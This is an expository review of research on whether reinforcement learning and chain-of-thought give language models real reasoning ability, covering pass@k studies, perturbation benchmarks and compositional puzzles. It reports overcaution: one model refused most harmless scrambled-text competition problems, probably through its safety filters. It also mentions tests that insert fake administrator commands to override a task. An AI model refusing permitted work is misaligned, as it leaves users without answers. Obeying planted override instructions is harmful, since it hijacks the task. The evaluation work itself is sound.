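In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a milder version of this pattern in open models for mathematics, code and visual problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems. On those problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. The base model solved 23 of the 30 hard competition problems in AIME 2024 at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

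A model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, which could inflate such counts, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k across the whole range of k.

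Later work found similar evidence in individual models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterwards. Given up to 64 attempts, the original model solved all 29. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the probability that Olmo would open with "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65, and that the model's predictions changed most in the first two tokens of a response. When the original model continued from an opening written by the trained one, it was about as accurate as the trained one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

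The strongest reply concerns the measure. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a problem with one success in eight attempts already has an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it narrows the variety of solutions. In the paper's experiments, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Such losses can hide gains on other problems. Early in training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, though a larger number went from solved to unsolved. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

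That result counts against the claim that reinforcement learning can never widen the range. But it doesn't prove that the new solutions were absent from the base model, because a model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Others attribute the disagreement to the length of training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training favours solutions the model already finds likely, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can expand the model's abilities. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the model mainly learned the answer format during a short initial phase. Another 2,000 steps then raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, a modest gain in reasoning. But in the experiments by Yue and Chen, pass@256 fell as training continued, so length alone cannot explain the disagreement.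 *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that a model can instead expand its abilities by practising simple subtasks it can already solve and combining them into longer solutions that the base model lacked.

One obstacle is clear from the mathematics of a common training method. It scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ and σ are the group's average and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by first training the model on a few worked solutions from a teacher model, for problems at or just beyond the limit of what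 the model being trained could solve. Over three rounds of this, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points compared with the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The new ideas came from the teacher model, so the result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding on distillation.

By 2026 the dispute had narrowed, but a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still calls it unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning improves reliability on problems the base model can already solve and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly distinguishes making known solutions reliable from discovering new ones, and assigns discovery to other methods, such as distillation, search and tools. Yue, Chen and Cai all worked with open models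 of at most 32 billion weights, so their results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

Greater reliability is valuable even if it adds no new abilities. Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A proof checker can do that for mathematics, but a car at a junction has to act on its first plan.

### What this implies for unfamiliar problems

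If cues matter as much as Wang and colleagues found, a model could fail on a new surface even when it has learned the method, because an unusual format may not trigger the reasoning that a familiar one would. New instances should cause less trouble, since the Cohere models applied the same procedures to different numbers. A problem that needs a method absent from the training data would be much harder.

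The locality account gives more reason to expect success on new combinations of facts. A model should be able to connect facts it has never seen together if it knows each link and writes down the right intermediate step. If a link is missing, it will tend to give the usual answer, which is dangerous in an unusual situation. If the written steps act as stored state, a model also needs room to write them when a problem takes more computation than a single pass allows, although more room cannot make up for missing knowledge.

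If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more reliable, it helps least with new rules, because problems the model never solves stay unsolved. If it can produce new solutions, it is more likely to help with the kinds of problem that developers include in training. Even then, the model learns through repeated attempts and a program that marks them, which a vehicle doesn't have when it meets a new situation on the road.

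## Does reasoning survive when a familiar problem is changed on the surface?

A model that has learned a method, and not just a set of answers, should solve newly written problems about as well as published ones of the same kind. In 2024 the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, but there was reason to doubt that they had learned a method, because the questions and answers had been on the web since 2021 and could have entered the training data.

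The most direct check was to write a new test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had annotators write arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K without help from any language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. They then removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. The resulting test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems.

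The two tests are hard to tell apart. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15-minute sessions, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so lower scores on GSM1k are unlikely to be due to harder problems.

Some models scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models of the time scored about the same on both tests. Contamination had probably inflated the GSM8K score of phi-2, a small Microsoft model that lost 6 points, but even phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems, which it had never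 seen.

Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test, though the developers of the leading models may instead have kept GSM8K out of their training data. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The prompts contained five solved examples, so this was a few-shot test of new instances.

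### How a perturbation test is built

A fresh test is expensive, and it gives only an overall difference. A perturbation test changes a known problem in a controlled way and compares accuracy before and after. To build one, a researcher replaces the details of a problem with variables and states which values make sense. The car-park problem then becomes a template: a car park has r rows of s spaces, cars fill c spaces, and then d cars leave. The number of free spaces is

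r · s − c + d, with d ≤ c ≤ r · s

A program can fill in the template thousands of times and calculate the right answer each time. Other changes have to be written by hand or by a model:

| Change | What the problem now contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 rows of 12 spaces; 31 cars arrive, 5 leave | 22 |
| New names | A stable with 4 rows of 12 stalls; 31 horses arrive, 5 leave | 22 |
| New numbers | 7 rows of 15 spaces; 68 cars arrive, 9 leave | 46 |
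| Extra step | The original details, after which staff close 3 of the free spaces | 19 |
| Irrelevant clause | The original details, and 8 of the cars that stay are electric | 22 |

Changing the names and numbers doesn't change the method. Adding a step makes the problem harder, so a drop in accuracy is less surprising. The irrelevant clause doesn't affect the solution, but a model that uses every number might add or subtract 8 and answer 30 or 14.

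### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Apple. The team turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each. They tested 25 models, ranging from open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with 2 billion weights to OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. The prompts usually contained eight examples with worked solutions.

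Most models scored lower when the names and numbers changed, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the range of scores on the variants, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a possible sign of contamination. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and for Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

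When the researchers added clauses that required more steps, accuracy fell further and varied more between sets of variants. This result is more about difficulty than surface changes.

Accuracy fell most when questions included clauses that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer. Every model lost accuracy, by up to 65%. Putting several solved versions of the same question into the prompt did not fix this, and neither did examples with similar distractions. The researchers suggest that training problems mostly contain only the information needed to solve them. A model that learned from such problems would have had little practice at ignoring irrelevant numbers.

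Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models probably imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason formally. The result with irrelevant clauses supports this best. A model that had learned how to count free spaces would ignore the electric cars, whereas a drop of a few points after the numbers are changed could have several causes, including chance.

### How much of the drop could be chance?

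A score on a limited number of questions is only an estimate. If a model's true accuracy is p and a test has n independent questions, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 · 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would therefore often score anywhere from 72% to 88%. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 variants, but the score on the originals still comes from 100 answers. With GSM1k's 1,205 problems, the standard error at the same accuracy is only 1.2 points, so an 8-point gap there is much harder to attribute to chance.

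Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of changed names and numbers with 20 of the 25 models. All were open-weight and had 2 to 27 billion weights. The researchers used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that allows for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁v + u_q

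Here P is the probability of a correct answer, and v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The random intercept u_q gives each of the 100 questions its own level of difficulty, so β₁ measures the effect of changing the details. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers redrew the 100 questions at random 2,000 times, keeping each question together with its variants, and refitted the model each time.

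Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. Phi-2 fell the most, from 60.0% to 39.7%, while the other seven lost between 7 and 9 points. Testing 20 models makes it more likely that at least one drop will appear significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, only phi-2's drop remained significant. The model had also lost accuracy on GSM1k, which is a quite different test.

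A real drop in score can fail a significance test, especially with only 100 questions. In this re-evaluation, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. That would be strong evidence of a general effect only if the models' results were independent. They all answered the same questions, so any peculiarity of those 100 originals would push their scores in the same direction.

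Długosz and colleagues found one such peculiarity in the variants, which contain larger numbers than the originals. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the biggest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12, so the share of numbers at or below some value differs by 12 percentage points between the originals and the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues had deliberately kept the ranges close and reported no significant increase.

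*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) confirmed that language models make more arithmetic mistakes with large numbers. It counted logical errors separately from calculation errors. When GSM8K questions were changed only slightly, the logical error rate rose by 6 percentage points for Google's smallest Gemma 2 model but by only about 1 point for GPT-4o, and it fell for two small models.

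Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers in GSM-Symbolic by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each question. For the car-park problem this gives log 4 + log 12 + log 31 + log 5 ≈ 3.9. Once they included this measure, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. It remained for phi-2, but the measure is crude and ignores, for example, whether an addition involves carrying. When phi-2 wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so its difficulty seems to have been mainly with calculation.

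The format of the prompt sometimes affected scores more than changes to the problem did. With the usual eight examples in the prompt, the base Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 55% on the original questions. Rewording the solutions in those examples lowered its score to 21%, and it often returned an empty answer. Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered its score by only 8 points.

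Random variation also accounts for another apparent sign of fragility. Mirzadeh and colleagues noted that Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores on the 50 sets of variants were about 15 points apart. Długosz and colleagues quote a standard deviation of 3.4 points across those sets. The highest and lowest of 50 draws from a normal distribution are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which here is about 15 points. The model did solve some versions of a question and fail others, but the wide range is not further evidence of fragility.

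The re-evaluation weakens the claim that changing names and numbers reveals a general lack of reasoning. But it did not test irrelevant clauses, harder variants, closed models, more recent models or any model above 30 billion parameters. A 65% drop is also far too large to be sampling error on 100 questions.

Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, ran the same test on one newer closed model, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, using 1,000 of the variants and their originals. With eight examples and a chain of thought, accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the variants. The model solved the original but failed the variant in 18 pairs, and did the reverse in 5. A split this uneven would be unlikely to arise by chance if the pairs were independent, but they come from the same 100 templates, and the errors cluster in a few of them.

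Kutakh also had the model write Python, either all at once or step by step. The drops were slightly larger, at 1.7 and 1.4 points, but the three methods did not differ significantly in how often a change of details altered the result. Unlike phi-2, this model had little trouble with arithmetic, so having a computer do it did not help. Code could even worsen the results when the model misread the question, because the computer then carried out the wrong calculation without error.

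### Scrambled competition problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of surface changes by altering the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems in 13 ways. A program can reverse each change exactly, and a person could do so with pen and paper.

| Type of change | Versions |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives; swap words for their opposites; wrap terms in meaningless symbols |
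| Mixing | Alternate two problems line by line, word by word or character by character |
| Reordering | Reverse the order of the sentences, the order of the words or the letters within each word |
| Grid | Write the text in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or back and forth in rows or columns |

With the letters of each word reversed, the car-park problem would begin "A rac krap sah 4 swor fo 21 secaps". The 12 becomes 21, so a model that guesses the words but doesn't reverse the number will get the wrong answer. The prompts were zero-shot and included a plain-English description of the change, except for "not not", which needs none. When the text mixed two problems, the prompt specified which one to solve.

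Golikov and colleagues tested three closed and five open-weight models, and counted an answer as wrong if the model reached a limit of 32,000 tokens. They give these average losses over the 13 changes:

| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 52%, mostly refusals |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking (open-weight) | 47% |
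| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B (open-weight, from Nvidia) | 53% |

According to the paper's abstract, the largest average loss among open-weight models is 54%, one percentage point above the figure for Nemotron-7B. The two test years have 60 problems in total, so the 3% loss for GPT-5.4 amounts to about two problems, far fewer than a difference of around 50% would represent.

Scores varied widely with the type of change, which the averages don't show. All the models coped fairly well with substitutions. The open-weight models did much worse when the change broke words into separate letters or arranged them in a grid. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on some of these tasks. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% and Qwen3 scored 16% when the text ran back and forth in rows. When it ran up and down in columns, their scores were 65% and about 1%.

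Tokenization is a plausible explanation. Scattered letters produce unfamiliar sequences of tokens, so the model has to reassemble the words before it can use what it learned in training. Reading down a column is even harder because the model takes in text line by line.

The model therefore has to recover the problem before solving it, and it can fail at either step. If it recovers the text in half of its attempts and solves 90% of the problems it recovers, it will score 45%, even though its mathematics is nearly as good as before. Nemotron-7B produced 27,000 tokens on average for text written around a rectangle and got none of the answers right, though some of those attempts probably reached the length limit before finishing. Low scores here are good evidence that open-weight reasoning models struggle with unusual text, but weaker evidence that they cannot do the mathematics.

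Golikov and colleagues ran a second experiment that required no decoding. They gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models, up to 120 billion weights, became less accurate on it. In the middle and late layers, the models they examined still directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while solving the last one. Attention is the weighting that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Lengthy decoding might interfere with the mathematics in the same way, but the experiment did not test this directly.

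The benchmark shows that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can handle problems presented in an unfamiliar form, but not that the original problems were new to them. Once a model has undone the change, it has the original AIME problem, which has been public since 2024 or 2025. If the model memorised the answer in training, the scrambling does not remove that advantage.

### Is a refusal a reasoning failure?

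Claude Opus 4.6 lost about as much accuracy as the weakest open-weight models, but in its case the loss came from refusing most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters caused the refusals, since people who try to trick a model into harmful output often disguise their requests with codes and reversed text. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

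The score combines two quantities:

accuracy = share of problems attempted × accuracy on those attempts

A model scores 50% if it attempts half the problems and solves all of those, or if it attempts every problem and gets half wrong. In the first case, the score doesn't show how well the model would have reasoned about the rest. Claude's 52% loss is therefore not evidence of poor reasoning, but Claude might not have matched GPT-5.4 even if it had attempted every problem.

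For someone who needs an answer, a refusal is still a failure. It shows that a harmless surface change can alter a model's behaviour as much as its accuracy. But the user can see that there is no answer and rephrase the question, which they would have no reason to do after a confident wrong number. A useful test would report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and include some problems that the model should decline to answer.

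### Graded changes

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) includes such problems. It changes the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, with five levels each. For six of the seven, a higher level means a stronger change, such as more spelling mistakes or more irrelevant sentences. A language model generated 5,673 candidates, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks, some of them relying on a language model. The prompts were zero-shot.

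Golsefid gives more weight to tests in which more of the text changed:

stability = Σ mᵢsᵢ / Σ mᵢ

For each test i, sᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and mᵢ measures how far the characters differ from the original. Stability is therefore a weighted accuracy. These are the results in per cent for the six kinds of change that leave the right answer the same:

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
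|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Spelling mistakes and noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Non-essential background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Changes of wording, spelling or layout hardly affected the first two models, a reasoning model from OpenAI and a general model from Google. Irrelevant sentences made little difference to them either, and clearly harmed only the older GPT-4o-mini. Even at the mildest level, these sentences reduced its accuracy to below 80% of its normal value, which Golsefid counts as a collapse.

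This suggests that newer models are much less distractible than those of 2024, but it doesn't repeat the earlier experiment. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote clauses that seemed to matter to the calculation, while Golsefid used only sentences that a language model judged irrelevant, which may be easier to ignore. The largest drops reported in 2024 still need a direct retest on current models.

Conflicting instructions lowered every model's accuracy. These instructions ranged from a hint that another operation might be better to a fake command from an administrator to override the task. Because the test counts only the answer to the original problem as correct, it measures which instruction a model follows at least as much as how well it reasons.

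The seventh kind of change makes the question unanswerable, so the model should point this out. All four models usually noticed when information was missing (92% to 95% of cases) or evidence was invented (78% to 90%). They did far worse when the question was based on something impossible. In the car-park problem, for example, 31 cars might arrive and 40 of them leave. The formula then gives 48 − 31 + 40 = 57 free spaces in a car park with 48. Three of the models noticed this kind of problem in only 7% to 8% of cases, and usually just calculated an answer.

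Phi-4-mini recognised 47%, although it was the weakest at ordinary problems. Being good at the calculation evidently does not guarantee that a model will check whether it makes sense. GPT-4o-mini scored all these responses, including its own, and no person checked a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a few misjudged answers could not explain the large gap between how often models noticed a missing fact and how often they noticed an impossible one.

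### Where fragility remains

Changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems now causes capable models to make errors in one or two problems out of a hundred. Older models with a few billion weights are less reliable, though poor arithmetic and the format of the prompt explain part of their drop in accuracy. This fits the earlier findings on the Cohere models.

Models differ more sharply when the text of a problem is presented in an unfamiliar way. Open-weight reasoning models that can solve competition problems in normal text may score almost nothing when the same text runs down the columns of a grid. The leading closed models mostly recover the text, though Gemini scores lower on columns and Claude refuses some problems. Spelling mistakes or an odd layout that leave the text readable cause much less difficulty for all but the weakest models.

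The problems with impossible premises reveal a different weakness. They look familiar but no longer make sense, and models often apply the usual method anyway. Unlike an unusual appearance, a familiar one gives a model no sign that extra care is needed.

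## Does reasoning carry over to longer problems and new combinations?

Some researchers train models on data they generated themselves, so they can be sure that a longer problem or a new combination of familiar parts is new to the model.

### Letter puzzles with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built an environment called DataAlchemy to test this. Each problem gives a short string of letters and a list of operations to apply in order, usually two. One operation, ROT13, replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The other, called "shift" here, moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL, ROT13 and then shift, the model should write the intermediate string NCCY as its chain of thought and CCYN as its answer.

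The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights from scratch on only such problems. They left certain pairs of operations out of training and tested the models on those pairs. A response counted as correct only if the steps and the answer matched exactly.

| Type of test | Example of training pairs | Example of test pair | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | ROT13 + ROT13 | ROT13 + ROT13 | 100% |
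| New combination | ROT13 + ROT13, ROT13 + shift, shift + ROT13 | shift + shift | 0.01% |
| One new operation | ROT13 + ROT13 | ROT13 + shift | 0% |
| Only new operations | ROT13 + ROT13 | shift + shift | 0% |

In the new-combination test, the models always wrote the right intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues think the models were copying the most similar chain from training. When a model trained only on ROT13 followed by shift was tested on the opposite order, all its answers were right but all its intermediate strings were wrong. The answers were right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. The researchers then paired shift with an operation that reverses the string, so that the order did matter, and accuracy on the swapped order was 0% for both steps and answers.

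Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five-letter string IGLLQ, one model left out the D and answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. Models trained only on two-step problems also failed on one-step and three-step problems.

The third kind of change was to the format. The researchers inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the prompt, and accuracy fell steadily as they changed more of it. Some of these edits also changed the problem, which weakens the evidence about format. Deleting one of two operations, for example, leaves a one-step problem.

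These failures are severe, but the training data was unusually uniform. A model that has seen only four-letter strings has no evidence that answers should match the question's length rather than always have four letters. Performance on other lengths improved when the researchers packed the training text so that its effective length varied. Adding a small share of examples with the missing operations (about 0.015%) also let the models learn them quickly. Zhao and colleagues regard such additions as a patch that slightly widens the range of problems familiar to the model. The results could equally mean that a little variety in the training data prevents much of the problem.

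### Do larger models fail in the same way?

Small models trained on letter puzzles may be poor evidence about models trained on much of the web. To address this, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 billion on the same puzzles. Both answered at random before this training and scored 100% on familiar pairs of operations after it. On a new pair of familiar operations, Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, neither could solve one-step problems, and on three-step problems they scored 0% and 0.3%.

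So a larger pretrained model still fails if its training on the task is this narrow. But the fine-tuning used about 3 million examples in a single format, which may have overridden more general behavior from pretraining. The puzzles also refer to the operations by labels such as "F1", so a model can learn what the labels mean only from the training examples. Explaining ROT13 in plain English to a model without this fine-tuning would be a different test, closer to ordinary zero-shot use. The researchers acknowledge that their puzzles lack the richness of natural language.

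They also support their view with a mathematical bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples,

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R̂_train is the average loss on n training examples, R_test is the expected loss on test problems, and B is the largest possible loss. The total variation distance Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to the same event. If none of the test combinations occur in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound then gives no information about performance on new combinations.

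### When familiar steps combine

A more useful guarantee has to consider the individual steps. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analyse a model that has learned each step of a task but has never seen the steps together. A model might have learned to translate English into French and French into German, for example, and then have to translate English into German. They prove that

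R_target ≤ (Bk / ln 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

where R_target is the expected loss on the whole task, Rᵢ is the expected loss on step i, T is the number of steps and k is the number of tokens per step.

The proof is based on the model's first mistake, before which it has written only correct steps, so its input still looks like the inputs it trained on. If it then picks a wrong token, it must have given the right one a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least ln 2. Every wrong final answer therefore implies such a loss on some familiar step. The factor in front of the sum doesn't grow with the number of steps, although the sum can.

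If the steps are unfamiliar too, the bound gains an extra term for each one. In theory, a new combination of well-learned steps is much less of a problem than a new step. The analysis covers models that learn from examples of correct steps. It leaves out reinforcement learning and searching through several possible solutions, both of which are common in current reasoning systems.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights. The model had to apply a list of operations to a string of Greek letters: reverse it, swap certain letters, double each letter, remove repeats, or move the first letter to the end. The training sets below differ in problem length, but each contains about 5,000 individual steps.

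| Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step problems, steps written out | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three-step problems, steps written out | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three- and five-step problems, steps written out | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three-step problems, answers only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

In another experiment, one operation appeared in training only as a one-step problem, while the others also appeared in longer chains. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation.

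These results are far better than DataAlchemy's, even though both studies included pretrained models. Training here was lighter and more varied, and the written steps contained more information. At each step, the model restated the current string and the remaining operations. When the researchers removed these notes, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%. This fits the earlier account that written steps store the model's state, but neither study shows which difference matters most.

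### From letter puzzles to word problems

Liang and colleagues looked for the same effect in school mathematics. They fine-tuned two models on 30,000 worked problems from MetaMathQA, a large training collection, and tested them on GSM8K. They drew one training set at random, and for the others they chose problems that differed from GSM8K in keywords, number of steps or size of answer.

| Training problems | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights |
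|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 39.1% | 79.2% |
| Different topics | 37.5% | 78.6% |
| Different number of steps | 36.6% | 79.5% |
| Different size of answer | 38.7% | 79.1% |

None of the changes lowered scores by more than 2.6 percentage points. But the researchers describe this as a shift within one family of problems, and the models' pretraining was the same in every case. Much of Qwen's ability cannot have come from the chosen examples, because it already scored 64% before fine-tuning. Llama 2 started at 2.5%, so its results are more informative. The complexity measure also counted both unusually low and unusually high numbers of steps, so the experiment doesn't show that training on short problems prepares a model for long ones.

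Samiei and colleagues propose a stricter test, which treats complexity as a distribution shift of its own. If C(x) is the complexity of the simplest solution to problem x, then every test problem should be more complex than any training problem:

min C(x_test) > max C(x_train)

A problem can be more complex than those in training because it takes more steps or because its structure is more complex, such as a scene with more objects and relationships. For example, a robot that has learned to put one block on another might have to clear a table before building a pyramid. A route-finding model might receive a network no larger than those in training, but with a much longer path between its furthest points.

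Samiei and colleagues argue that more data alone can't solve this, because someone can always construct a problem more complex than any in the training set. A model must be able to extend its reasoning as far as a problem requires. The nine-step Greek-letter problems meet their condition, but the word problems do not.

### How a model learned to reason

A problem can also change subject without getting longer. In *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) tested this on working out what an ambiguous name refers to. For example, in a sentence about completing an orbit in 88 days, "Mercury" is the planet rather than the metal or the singer. The models had up to 4 billion weights and trained on Wikipedia. Some scored each candidate separately, while others wrote out their reasoning and chose from a shortlist.

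On familiar kinds of text, reasoning brought no benefit at the largest size. Scoring candidates separately gave 81.0% accuracy, and the best reasoning model reached 80.5%. The researchers then tested the models, without further training, on fan encyclopedias about subjects such as Lego and Star Trek. They counted only cases where the right entry was among the candidates. Here the way a model had learned to reason made a large difference, as the results for models with 0.6 billion weights show:

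| Method, after training on Wikipedia | Accuracy on the fan encyclopedias |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, trained by distillation | 74.6% |
| Scoring each candidate separately | 66.0% |
| Choosing from the shortlist without reasoning | 60.8% |
| Reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning | 48.3% |

Among models with 4 billion weights, reasoning was the best method when trained by distillation and the worst when trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored 83.7%, about a point below its 26-billion-weight teacher, and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 78.0%. These two models came from different families, which weakens the comparison, but the researchers report the same order in both families.

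The order changed once the models could train on 100 examples from each encyclopedia. When applied to the distilled models, reinforcement learning did better than further distillation at all three sizes, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. It also reduced accuracy more on the original kind of text, by 2.0 to 5.8 points on a set of news articles, compared with at most 1.4 for distillation. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance.

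Earlier work on mathematics suggested that distillation can teach a model new reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already does. The results on the encyclopedias fit that pattern, but "distillation" covers several methods. Accuracy was about the same whether the 4-billion-weight student learned from the teacher's reasoning or its own, as long as training penalised it for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher rated as likely. When the student learned from its own reasoning and was instead penalised for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher rated as unlikely, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.9%.

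### Puzzles that grow

The most disputed study of longer problems used puzzles whose size a researcher can increase without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, chose four:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
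- **Checker jumping:** make n red and n blue pieces on a line swap sides, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River crossing:** ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- **Blocks world:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A simulator checked every move. The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and took 25 samples at each puzzle size. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles and used fewer tokens, while the reasoning versions did better on medium-sized ones. On large puzzles, both versions' accuracy fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, despite having plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues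 concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, replied that the tests had mostly measured things other than reasoning. One of its objections is beyond dispute. The river-crossing puzzle with a three-person boat has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the researchers scored every attempt as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that the puzzle is solvable only if the boat holds at least four people or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs, where k is the boat's capacity, so the limit for a three-person boat is five pairs. This invalidates the river-crossing results for six or more pairs but doesn't affect the other three puzzles.

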